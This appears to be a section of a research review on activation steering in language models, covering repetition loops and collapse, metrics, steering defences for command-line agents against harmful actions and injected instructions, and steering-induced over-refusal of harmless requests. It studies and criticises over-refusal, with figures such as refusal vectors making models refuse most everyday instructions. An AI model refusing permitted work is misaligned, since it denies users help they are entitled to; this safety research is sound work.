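Repetition rose with the share of tokens steered. When the model was prompted for the same behaviour instead, rep-3 stayed at 0.01. These figures are averages across answers, so a rep-3 of 0.12 could mean mild repetition in most answers or severe loops in a few.

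Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, looked for the parts of a model that cause repetition. They gave models inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack" and found the layers that most favoured another "Jack" over "Jackson". They then strengthened the SAE features in those layers one at a time. They labelled a feature a repetition feature if strengthening it raised a repetition score to at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next table gives the scores on questions that ask for lists when the team changed all the repetition features in a layer or strengthened an equal number of randomly chosen features.

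| Model and layer | No change | Random features up | Repetition features up | Repetition features down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 9 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 24 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.19 |

The high scores in the fourth column are partly due to selection, since the team chose these features because they increased repetition. The last column is better evidence that the features help cause repetition, because the team did not choose them based on the effect of weakening them. Weakening them made little difference on ordinary questions, where the models repeated themselves less to begin with.

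These results show that some directions inside a model can cause loops. It is still a conjecture that a refusal or sycophancy vector causes loops by activating the same directions. It is also unclear how far the context alone can sustain a loop. Researchers could test this by switching off the steering once a loop has begun and checking whether the model recovers.

A common remedy for loops in unsteered models is a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. According to *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, a penalty of at least 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. But at 1.30, one model could no longer write working code, which has to reuse the same names and symbols. In 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust programming task, its output ran to the length limit while its syntax got steadily worse. An operator who adds a strong penalty to stop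 loops caused by steering could make the model worse at other tasks.

### Abrupt onset and uneven limits

The ICML study tested seven behaviours related to alignment and found that collapse set in abruptly. Steering strength alone did not predict collapse, because some behaviours were more vulnerable than others and the same vector could be safer in one direction than in the other.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) found a similar asymmetry with CAA vectors for sycophancy, refusal and hallucination in four models. The researchers regenerated any answer that reached a cap of 2,056 tokens, raising the cap to 4,096. Answers still failed in only two conditions, both in Llama 3.1. Steering away from refusal caused failures on 7 of 24 prompts and steering towards hallucination caused failures on 5 of 24, while steering in the opposite directions caused none.

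Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built a vector that made a model's written reasoning longer or shorter. They applied it to four models at a range of strengths, with about ten prompts per strength in each of five runs. Steering towards longer reasoning lengthened answers gradually at first. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the median answer grew from 203 to 258 tokens as the strength rose from 0 to 40. Beyond a certain strength, answers grew towards the 2,048-token cap, and then none finished properly.

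Steering towards shorter reasoning had a much narrower useful range. The models shortened their answers by at most 12 to 30%, and then suddenly returned nothing. One plausible explanation is that a vector for brevity raises the probability of the end token at every position, so the answer is empty once that token becomes the most likely first token.

The strengths at which the models still worked differed by a factor of 50. Bhandari and Wade used steering vectors of length 1 and measured the average length of the activations at the steered layer, so the steering strength can be compared with the size of the activations it changes. The last column in the table divides the highest clean strength by that average.

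| Model | Strengths with few or no failures | Average activation length | Largest push relative to activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −40 to 40 | 267.1 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −200 to 200 | 403.3 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6 to 8 | 9.4 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | −4 to 4 | 10.4 | 0.38 |

Dividing the steering strength by activation length removes most of the difference between the models but leaves a nearly sixfold gap. Qwen tolerated a much larger raw strength than Llama but a smaller strength relative to the length of its activations. Anyone reusing one model's steering settings on another would need to scale the strength and then test for collapse again.

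Bhandari and Wade also compared the ordinary 16-bit versions of these models with versions compressed to 8 and 4 bits per weight, as operators often do to save memory. The models collapsed at broadly the same points, but compression to 4 bits lowered Mistral's accuracy on GSM8K from 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering. An evaluator who compared a steered 4-bit Mistral with an unsteered 16-bit one would mistake the damage from compression for an effect of steering.

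In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) found similar differences when they steered four models for and against sycophancy. They applied the same ten strengths, from −6 to 30, to each model and counted an answer as degenerate if it looped or was nearly empty. They treated a setting's results as usable if at most 20% of the answers were degenerate, and called the setting a crash if at least 80% were degenerate in all five versions of the experiment, which differed in how the model handled stored memories about the user.

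| Model | Usable | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.5 to 2.5 | −6, and 6 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.5 to 2.5, and partly at 6 | 20 or more |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Whole range | Never |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | Whole range | Never |

The choice of layer could matter as much as the strength. Sharma and colleagues normally steered around layer 20. In a later check on Mistral at a strength of 2.5, degenerate answers made up 5% of the total at layer 20, 58% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 16. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so the same push may be relatively larger at an earlier one. An earlier edit also passes through more layers. They did not test either explanation.

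Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source text at steering strengths that badly degraded smaller ones. They tested 13 models from three families, so this is broader evidence than the two-model comparisons by Hao and colleagues and by Sprejer and colleagues, which gave conflicting results. However, it comes from summaries rather than refusals.

### Fewer attacks and more broken output in command-line agents

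Command-line agents are language models that carry out tasks on a computer by writing commands, reading the results and writing more commands. In *Agent MechSuits*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used steering to stop three such agents from taking harmful actions.

Before each action, a simple classifier reads the activation of the last token at one layer and estimates whether the action will be harmful. It was right on 99.2% of test steps for Llama 3.1 8B, 97.5% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 95.4% for Gemma 2 9B. If the classifier flags a step, the system adds a constant to the ten entries of the activation that matter most to the classifier, at every token position. It tries several strengths, and another language model rates the resulting actions for safety and usefulness on scales from 0 to 10. The system then picks the strength with the highest value of

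0.6 × safety + 0.4 × usefulness

To evaluate the method, Luo and colleagues took the first harmful step from each malicious test task. GPT-4o judged whether the new output still attempted the attack and whether it had collapsed. An output counted as a repetition loop if it contained the same or nearly the same phrase at least three times, and as an abrupt truncation if it stopped mid-sentence and did not recover.

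| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: attack success | Llama: collapse | Qwen 2.5 7B: attack success | Qwen: collapse | Gemma 2 9B: attack success | Gemma: collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 73.8% | 2.4% | 91.3% | 4.4% | 92.9% | 0% |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 47.6% | 2.4% | 82.6% | 8.7% | 64.3% | 0% |
| Earlier steering method | 42.9% | 13.0% | 73.9% | 8.7% | 71.4% | 0% |
| Agent MechSuits | 16.7% | 28.3% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

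Luo and colleagues report that average attack success fell from 86.0% to 13.4%, while average collapse rose from 2.2% to 18.5%. However, the three attack rates in their table average 11.8%, not 13.4%. The averages would match if the rate for Llama were 21.4% instead of 16.7%. With either average, the reduction in attack success and the increase in collapse are both far larger than with the safety reminder.

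These are small tests. Most of the percentages fit samples of about 42 steps for Llama, 23 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma. If Gemma's sample was 14 steps, its collapse rate of 14.3% represents two outputs.

The rule for choosing the steering strength may favor strengths that cause collapse. An output with 10 points for safety and none for usefulness scores 6, while an output with 5 points for each scores 5. If the rating model rates a meaningless loop as perfectly safe, the rule can select it over a readable answer that is only partly safe.

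A separate experiment suggests that collapse is avoidable in some settings. The Qwen agent was working on harmless tasks when it read text containing a malicious instruction. Steering at that point cut attack success from 86.7% to 6.7% without collapse. But the researchers had to choose when to steer, because the classifier did not reliably recognise this type of attack.

### Measuring repetition

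The simplest measures count sequences of n words. For a single text:

rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

distinct-n = (number of distinct n-word sequences) / (total number of n-word sequences)

On the same text, distinct-n is therefore 1 − rep-n. Suppose that a steered model writes "I cannot help with that" three times. The text has 15 words and 13 three-word sequences, the first being "I cannot help" and the last "help with that". Only five of them are distinct, because the sequence starts again every five words. This gives

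rep-3 = 1 − 5/13 ≈ 0.62

Without the repetition, rep-3 would be 0. With two copies it is 0.38, and with ten it is 0.90.

These scores depend on the length of the text. If the same three sentences came at the end of a 400-word answer that otherwise repeated nothing, only 8 of the 398 three-word sequences would be repeats, and rep-3 would be 0.02. A "loop" label from the judge in *Agent MechSuits* would still be correct. Longer texts also naturally repeat common phrases more often, so a steered model that merely writes more can seem more repetitive. Comparing answers of similar length, or calculating the score over a moving window of text, reduces both problems.

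Counting exact sequences also misses some loops. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Qwen 3.5 and Mistral models sometimes repeated a fixed frame while changing the words inside it. Each new word creates new sequences, which lowers rep-n. The paper also reports very long outputs just below the repetition threshold, and short, extremely repetitive ones that still ended with a suitable answer. A limit on length or repetition alone would miss some of these cases.

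### Why perplexity can miss a loop

Each repetition makes a loop less surprising to a language model, so perplexity falls. Suppose that the model assigns a probability of 5% to each word in the first "I cannot help with that", 90% to each word in the second copy and 98% to each word in the third. Treating each word as one token, the first sentence has a perplexity of 20. For all three copies,

PPL = exp(−(5 ln 0.05 + 5 ln 0.90 + 5 ln 0.98) / 15) ≈ 2.8

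The repetition makes the text look much more natural when measured by perplexity. Each further copy brings the perplexity closer to 1, its lowest possible value.

Low perplexity does not rule out a repetition loop, though a rise in perplexity is a useful warning. Yao and colleagues tested unsteered models with greedy decoding and with beam search, which follows several possible continuations and keeps the ones with the highest overall probability. On academic questions, beam search raised Llama 3.1 8B's repetition score from 0.21 to 0.52, while perplexity fell from 14.6 to 8.6. For Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity both rose. Both also rose in the *Right Token, Right Time* results, probably because steering made the models choose odd words as well as repeated ones.

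Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, combine perplexity with a measure of repetition. Before studying side effects, they found the widest range of strengths at which every sampled answer passed two tests:

- Perplexity, as measured by the unsteered model, was at most 20% higher than without steering.
- The unique-content ratio, which falls as a text repeats itself, was at least 0.3.

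The perplexity test catches text that is strange but not repetitive, such as a string of unrelated words, while the unique-content test catches fluent loops. The unique-content threshold is fairly lenient. If the ratio means distinct words divided by all words, three copies of "I cannot help with that" score 5/15, or 0.33, and pass, while four copies score 0.25 and fail.

The resulting ranges varied considerably between behaviours. In Gemma 3 4B, the limit was ±0.008 for the most fragile vector and ±0.06 for the most robust, after scaling for the layer. The limits ranged from ±0.02 to ±0.1 in Gemma 3 12B and from ±0.3 to ±0.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B. An operator who tested only one vector could easily set the strength too high for another, even in the same model.

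### Detecting answers that stop too early or too late

Neither of those tests is designed to catch truncation. The cut-off answer "To reset your password, open the" contains no repetition, and its perplexity may be normal. To detect truncation, a researcher has to record how the answer ended.

Bhandari and Wade use a measure called termination failure. An answer fails if the model does not produce an end token within 2,048 tokens, if a detector finds the same sequence repeated back to back, or if more than half of the text is repetition. They report the share of answers that fail at each strength:

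failure rate = failed answers / all generated answers

They track empty answers as well, since these were the typical failure when they steered towards brevity.

Sharma and colleagues distinguish the cap rate, the share of answers that reach the length limit (512 tokens in their experiments), from the artifact rate, the share that are degenerate. At a steering strength of 20, between 87 and 92% of Phi-3.5 Mini's answers reached the limit, but fewer than 2% were degenerate. Most were coherent but needed more than 512 tokens. Regenerating the capped answers with a higher limit, as the researchers did in *How Far Can You Steer?*, separates long answers from endless ones.

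The artifact rate includes any answer shorter than 20 characters. This makes sense for Sharma and colleagues' prompts, which ask for a recommendation and an explanation. In a test that uses harmful requests, the same rule would discard "I can't help." as broken output, although it is a complete refusal.

A judge model can handle such cases by reading the answer in context. It can also recognise loops in which the words change slightly, as Luo and colleagues' definition requires. But judges can disagree with each other. In Sharma and colleagues' experiments, three judges gave sycophancy rates up to 45 points apart for the same answers. Loops should be easier to spot than sycophancy, but it would still be sensible to check a judge against counts of repeated sequences and a sample of human ratings.

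All these measures need written answers. Bhandari and Wade first tried to track the damage with MMLU, scoring the model's choice of letter after it had read each question. Because they steered only the last token, the steering was applied just once per question, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. When they steered all the tokens in the prompt, accuracy fell from 80% to 36%. They switched to GSM8K, where the steering affects each new token.

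### How collapse distorts safety results

Attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so a method that broke the model completely would reduce it to zero. The metric can count "I cannot help with that", written three times, as a success for the defence, even though this refusal is also a loop by Luo and colleagues' definition. It can also count a string of meaningless symbols as a success, because the string is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer.

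In *Agent MechSuits*, attacks on the steered Llama 3.1 8B agent succeeded on 16.7% of harmful steps and failed on 83.3%, but 28.3% of the outputs collapsed. The share of outputs that were both safe and usable was 55.0% if no collapsed output was also a successful attack, and 71.7% if every successful attack was also a collapse. Both figures are well below 83.3%, though still much higher than the 23.8 to 26.2% that the same calculation gives for the unsteered agent.

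Sharma and colleagues met the same problem when they steered Llama 3.1 8B against sycophancy at a strength of −6. Sycophancy seemed to fall at some layers, but at those layers 5 to 47% of the answers were degenerate and accuracy was only 3 to 15%. They concluded that the model was answering badly rather than correcting the user, so they report such crashes separately and do not count them as successful defences.

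Removing broken answers before analysis can also skew the results, because the answers that remain may not be typical. Bhandari and Wade point out that steering towards longer reasoning causes more failures, and that the failed answers tend to be the longest. Suppose five answers have lengths of 200, 250, 300, 2,048 and 2,048 tokens, and the last two reached the cap. The median of all five is 300. Removing the two failures lowers the median to 250, which makes the steering's effect on length look smaller than it was.

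The same bias can affect a safety rate. If a share d of the answers is missing and the rate of harmful answers among the rest is r, then the true rate could be anywhere from

(1 − d)r to (1 − d)r + d

If 20% of answers are missing and 10% of the rest are harmful, the harmful rate across all answers is between 8% and 28%. If only 2% are missing, at the same rate among the rest, it is between 9.8% and 11.8%. The upper limit assumes that every missing answer would have been harmful, which is unlikely for answers that are pure gibberish, but less so for answers that began coherently and ran into the length limit.

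*How Far Can You Steer?* removed 12 of its 288 sets of answers (4%) before judging. Each set contained one unsteered answer and one steered in each direction. All 12 removed sets came from Llama 3.1, including 7 of its 24 sets for refusal, so the removals were concentrated in the condition where steering was least stable.

Collapse can affect which strength a researcher chooses to study. Bhandari and Wade had planned to compare the models' accuracy at the strength that produced half of the largest observed change in length. But when every answer failed, their program recorded the length as zero, and that drop was often the largest change. The chosen strength was then close to the point of collapse. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers failed at the neighbouring strengths, but by 53 points where at least 30% did.

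They corrected this by excluding any strength with a failure rate above 10% when choosing where to measure, but still reported the failures. For sentiment steering, which did not have this problem, the drop at the chosen strengths was only 2 to 5 points in the 16-bit models. Sharma and colleagues report the share of degenerate answers with every result and, when comparing two settings, use only questions that received a usable answer in both. Fewer than 2% of the answers in their main results were degenerate, and including them changed the rates by less than one point.

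## Refusals of harmless and sensitive requests

Over-refusal means declining a request that is safe to answer, usually one that resembles a harmful request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a question about a video game. Unsteered models over-refuse too, but steering towards refusal makes the problem worse. In Phi-3 Mini, it raised the refusal rate on WildGuard's harmless prompts from 6% to 68%.

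### Which harmless requests go first

Suppose a model gives each request a single refusal score and refuses when the score is above 3.5. Steering adds the same amount to every score. The scores in this table are invented.

| Request | No steering | Push of 0.5 | Push of 1 | Push of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | 0.5, answers | 1.0, answers | 1.5, answers | 4.0, refuses |
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | 2.8, answers | 3.3, answers | 3.8, refuses | 6.3, refuses |
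| Malware, disguised as role-play | 3.1, answers | 3.6, refuses | 4.1, refuses | 6.6, refuses |
| Malware, asked for plainly | 5.0, refuses | 5.5, refuses | 6.0, refuses | 8.5, refuses |

With a push of 0.5, the model refuses the disguised request for malware and still answers the programming question, which is what the operator wants. A push of 1 stops no other harmful requests, but it makes the model refuse the programming question too. No push helps with the plainly harmful request, because the model already refused it.

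If the model refuses whenever a score s exceeds a threshold T, a push of α changes the outcome only for requests with

T − α < s ≤ T

The effect of steering therefore depends on which requests lie in that band. Harmless requests with alarming words probably do, and most requests from users are harmless. *AlphaSteer* (2025) identifies over-refusal as the drawback of adding a refusal vector to every input.

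Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBench*, measured how often models refused harmless requests written to resemble harmful ones. For each of four models, they took 50 harmful prompts that the model had answered and had another language model write 29 variants of each. Nineteen variants kept the harmful intent, five were harmless prompts with the same structure, and five were harmless prompts with the same alarming words. The table shows refusal rates before and after the team added a refusal vector to every input.

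| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless variants refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1% → 95.6% | 1.4% → 33.2% | 66.5% → 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2% → 89.9% | 0.8% → 36.8% | 62.0% → 40.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% → 88.4% | 2.9% → 52.2% | 68.3% → 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 87.1% | 1.2% → 71.6% | 58.4% → 41.2% |

With steering, Gemma went from answering nearly all the harmless variants to refusing most of them. In Llama and Gemma, refusals rose sharply for both kinds of harmless variant, so alarming words were only part of the cause. Conditional steering lowered Llama's MMLU accuracy by only 0.07 points but raised its refusals of the harmless variants by 26 points.

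Strong enough steering toward refusal also makes models refuse harmless requests like the bread recipe. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, added a refusal vector while three models answered 100 everyday instructions from each of two collections, Alpaca and Guanaco. The models refused none of these instructions without the vector, but with it Llama 3.1 8B refused 96% of the Alpaca instructions and 64% of the Guanaco ones. The figures were 42% and 6% for Mistral 7B, and 18% and 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

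Researchers who study how refusal works count it as a success when a vector makes a model refuse harmless requests. Cheng and colleagues test a refusal vector partly by whether it makes a model refuse Alpaca instructions, and Arditi and colleagues chose their vectors partly by how well they induced refusal. An operator who uses one of these vectors as a safeguard gets one selected partly for its ability to cause over-refusal.

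Safety training may explain why some harmless requests start out close to the refusal boundary. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the weight changes that different training examples would produce in Llama 2 7B Chat. The changes from harmful examples were similar to one another, and they were closer to the changes that would teach the model to refuse borderline harmless prompts than to those that would teach it to answer them. Training a model to refuse harmful requests could therefore make it more likely to refuse borderline harmless ones too.

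The same team plotted the model's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. The two groups were visibly separate at layer 13 and overlapped more in later layers. The plots compress thousands of dimensions into a few, so the overlap doesn't prove that later layers lose the distinction.

### Harmfulness and refusal inside the model

The invented scores use a single quantity for both the model's judgment that a request is harmful and its decision to refuse. There is good evidence that models represent these at least partly separately.

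Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the template text that follows it. They focused mainly on harmless instructions that the model refused and harmful ones that it answered. Activations at the end of the instruction grouped mainly by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the template grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. A wrongly refused request therefore resembled other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and other refused requests at the end of the template.

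Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each instruction, asking whether the instruction could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless instructions, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

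The first result is the stronger evidence, because a direction that only produced refusals should have favoured "No". The second is ambiguous, because a model would answer "No" if its judgement had not changed, but it might also do so if steering had pushed it towards words of refusal. A reader of the team's forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, asked what would happen without the two prescribed answers. The team replied that the results could be mixed, and that the steered model might ignore the question and decline to answer.

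Wu and colleagues separated the harmfulness and refusal directions in another way. To find the harmfulness direction, they switched off the attention heads most responsible for refusal and compared harmful with harmless prompts. To find the refusal direction, they measured how activations changed when those heads were on, and subtracted the change on harmless prompts from the change on harmful ones. The two directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a cosine similarity of about −0.9, and about as unrelated as random directions in deep layers.

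They then added the harmfulness direction while the models responded to 100 ambiguous prompts. Some were requests for a short piece of writing, and others were requests for advice, such as how to silence someone.

| Model | Prompts given a harmful reading | Refused, out of those |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 74 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96 | 90 |

Llama usually answered with something grim and a warning. In one case, a calm scene by the water became one that smelled of burning rubbish. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused once they represented a prompt as harmful. Of the three models, only Llama therefore showed a clean separation between harmfulness and refusal. In the other two, representing a prompt as harmful appears to lead directly to refusal. *HARC* (2026) also reports separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, and fine-tunes models to couple them more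 tightly.

Adding a vector that represents only refusal makes the model more likely to decline, but adds no information about the request. The activations may still represent the question about the Python process as harmless, yet the vector can make the model refuse anyway. Arditi and colleagues took their vectors from the template text after the instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly track whether the model refuses.

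Replacing the refusal vector with a harmfulness vector wouldn't solve the problem, because adding it to every input makes harmless requests look harmful to the model. A more promising approach is to measure the model's activations along the harmfulness direction without changing them, and to steer only when the value is high.

### Test sets for over-refusal

XSTest has 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 unsafe ones that contrast with them. The unsafe prompts matter because a model could get a perfect score on the safe ones by never refusing anything. OKTest has 300 safe questions containing harmful words but no unsafe ones, so researchers need to pair it with another test. Both sets are small. On XSTest, answering two more safe prompts raises the share answered from 93.6% to 94.4%.

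XSTest and OKTest are now largely too easy for current models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran ten public test suites on production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Frontier models refused almost nothing in XSTest and OKTest, but they refused between 15.2% and 45.2% of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer set. A researcher who used only XSTest could conclude that such a model does not over-refuse.

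*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports results on three datasets, FalseReject, PHTest and OR-Bench. On the hard part of OR-Bench, Jordan found that most of Claude Opus 5's refusals came from a separate classifier run by the provider, so steering the model would not remove them.

Models that take audio input also refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 refused an average of 66.2% of harmless queries. All the models tested refused less often when they also received a written description of the background. Testing prompts without context can therefore overstate how often a model would refuse the same requests in a real conversation.

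The *PatchBench* variants solve a different problem because they are close to the particular failure that an operator is trying to repair. But a language model wrote them, following instructions that the team settled on after checking about 50 sets by hand, so a few "harmless" variants may be ones that an operator would want refused.

### Scoring a reply as a refusal

The cheapest way to detect a refusal is to search the reply for stock phrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) goes a step further and adds up the probability that the model assigns to every phrase y in a list S:

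P(refuse | x) = Σ P(y | x), for y in S

This measure detects a growing tendency to refuse before it shows in the text. But its list of refusal phrases includes "No,", which also begins a correct answer to "Is it dangerous to eat apple skin?", and "It is not recommended to", which could open sensible medical advice. The list also contains both "I cannot" and "I cannot fulfill this request", so the longer phrase is counted twice unless the calculation requires the reply to end after the phrase. Any list will also miss refusals that use unusual words.

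A safety classifier is the wrong tool for measuring over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a refusal of a harmless question is safe content, so Llama Guard 3 correctly labels it safe and misses the over-refusal. On fine-tuned Gemma models, Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching did.

WildGuard, a classifier released with the benchmark of the same name, has a separate label for refusals. Canesse and colleagues compared it with the majority vote of three people on 202 replies and found 92.6% agreement. It missed 11 of the 78 replies that people had called refusals and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 124, so the true over-refusal rates in their experiments are probably a little higher than the reported ones.

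Partial refusals are harder. XSTest's scoring instructions give a judge three categories:

- Full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate.
- Full refusal includes replies that only offer something else, such as decorating a piñata instead of smashing it.
- Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a reply calls killing time at the airport unsafe and then suggests ways to do it.

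Under these rules, a steered model that gives a confused answer about the Python process still counts as fully complying. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) instead uses a scale from 1 (no refusal) to 5 (a broad shutdown that also blocks related safe requests). A refusal that offers a useful alternative scores 2, as does an answer that hedges and leaves out key details. The reply about decorating the piñata could therefore count as a full refusal in one paper and a mild one in the other.

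Testing each prompt only once also hides variation in whether a model refuses it. When Jordan retried refused prompts four times, the models answered some of them on some attempts and refused them on others. Many steering experiments avoid this variation with greedy decoding, but then a request just below the refusal boundary looks as unlikely to be refused as one far below it.

### Requests where a flat refusal can do harm

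For the question about the Python process, the right reply is simply an answer. Other requests really are sensitive, and the best reply is often help with limits:

- Someone who describes thoughts of suicide needs a kind reply, encouragement to contact a crisis line or a trusted person, and no information about methods.
- Someone who has taken too many painkillers needs to hear that they should get medical help immediately, even if they feel well.
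- Someone who suspects that a partner is tracking their phone needs advice on finding the tracker safely, which overlaps with information on how trackers work.
- A system administrator may need to understand a security flaw in order to fix it, but not a working attack on someone else's network.

"I can't help with that" may be the worst reply to the first three requests, since it can discourage a person from asking anyone else. A refusal vector is likely to affect these requests strongly because they share vocabulary with harmful ones. A single scale from answering to refusing also has no setting for a reply that gives the emergency advice but leaves out the dose.

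Unsteered models can already distinguish requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, from requests for an explanation of the same topic. Jordan took 265 requests of the first kind that production models refused on some attempts. After he had them rewritten as requests for an explanation, the models answered 263 of them every time. Steering every request towards refusal could remove that ability.

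Ordinary refusal rates would not show the loss. A keyword search may count a reply as a refusal when it withholds a dose but tells the user to call an ambulance, while a safety classifier passes a cold one-line refusal. A better test would specify what the reply to each request must contain and what it must leave out, and score the two separately.

### Steering towards safe alternatives

Two methods are meant to change what a model offers in place of a harmful answer. In *SAFESTEER*, Ghosh, Ziser and colleagues (2025) aim for safe replies that stay on topic without an explicit refusal, for uses such as characters in crime games. They build one vector for each category of harm by subtracting the average activation on unsafe text in that category from the average on safe text. One version keeps only the half of the differences with the greatest length, on the theory that small ones are mostly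 noise. During generation, they add the vector at every token position in one layer.

The safe examples can be unrelated to the category. These are the best results for Llama 3 8B when steering used everyday Alpaca instructions as the safe examples. An automatic scorer assigned the ratings, which typically range from 0 to 4.

| Category | Unsafe replies | Helpfulness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
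| Adult content | 87.5% → 0% | 0.87 → 1.00 | 2.72 → 3.54 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 92.5% → 0% | 1.01 → 1.22 | 2.95 → 2.73 |
| Physical harm | 80% → 0% | 1.25 → 0.95 | 2.98 → 2.52 |

Unsafe replies also fell to zero with harmless examples written to match each category, but coherence dropped by about one point in all three categories. Some replies may have counted as safe only because they were incoherent. Llama 2 7B was harder to steer, and its unsafe replies about adult content fell only from 70% to 60%. These are the best results among several settings. The main experiments do not test whether SafeSteer makes models refuse harmless prompts.

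Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, keep the refusal and try to add something useful after it. Their method has three parts.

1. A gate decides whether to steer. It measures the cosine similarity between the prompt's last activation and a refusal vector at every layer, and steers if the average is above zero.
2. Two vectors shape the reply. The refusal vector is the average activation on harmful prompts that the model refused minus the average on harmful prompts that it answered. The alternative vector contrasts refusals that explain the danger and suggest something safe with bare refusals of the same prompts. The team removes any part of it that lies along the refusal vector.
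3. A schedule changes the strengths as the reply gets longer. For token i, with a limit of 512 tokens, the strengths in Llama 3.1 8B are

refusal: 1.5 × (1 − √(i/512))

alternative: 1.0 × (1 + √(i/512))

The refusal strength starts at 1.5, falls to 0.75 by token 128 and reaches zero at the limit. The alternative strength rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and then to 2.0.

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on 1,345 harmful prompts from four benchmarks. GPT-4o judged whether each reply offered an alternative (an explanation or a source of support) and whether it leaked anything that would help with the harmful goal. The last column in the table is the product of the two rates before it.

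| Model | Offers an alternative | Leaks, among those | Leaks, among all replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 24.5% | 8.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 89.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 7.2% |

In Llama, the share of replies that offered a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%, but replies that offered an alternative and also included something harmful became about six times as common. The last column leaves out harmful replies without an alternative, so it does not give the total rate of harm. Qwen already offered alternatives most of the time, and its share barely rose.

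The refusal vector limited the leaks; with the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of Llama's alternatives leaked. People agreed with GPT-4o on 98% of 200 sampled replies, but GPT-4o-mini flagged about twice as many leaks as GPT-4o, so the exact rates depend on the judge. ALTSTEER still had the highest rate of safe alternatives under either judge.

Llama complied with 93.6% of XSTest's safe prompts both with and without ALTSTEER, while Qwen's compliance rate fell from 96.8% to 95.2% with it. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed. These effects were small largely because the gate was off for most harmless prompts. But the method is limited because the gate detects a leaning towards refusal rather than harm. It may stay off when the model is about to answer a harmful request, and turn on when the model is about to refuse a harmless one. Llama's overall refusal rate on harmful prompts fell slightly,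 from about 85% to 84%.

ALTSTEER is therefore best understood as a way to improve refusals the model would have made anyway. The team notes that having the model rewrite its bare refusals may give better replies when an operator can run a second pass. ALTSTEER and SafeSteer were both tested on requests for help with doing harm, so the results are weak evidence of how they would affect replies to someone who is in danger themselves.

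### Steering away from refusal

*SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2025) steers models in the opposite direction to a refusal vector so that they refuse fewer harmless requests. It computes the vector from 64 harmful and 64 harmless questions, and steers only in the middle layers, where the refusal vector raises the scores of words such as "cannot" and "reject".

To decide which way to steer, SCANS adds a positive opening such as "Sure" to the user's request. It records how the activation changes between the end of the request and the end of the added opening, and compares that change with the average change for known harmful requests. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, it treats the request as safe. The edit is

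h′ = h + σαv

where σ is −1 for a request that it treats as safe and +1 for one that it treats as harmful. Every request therefore gets a push, in one direction or the other.

| Model | XSTest, safe refused | XSTest, unsafe refused | OKTest, refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100% → 93.5% | 53.7% → 0.3% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 20.3% → 0.3% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
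| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 19.0% → 3.0% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
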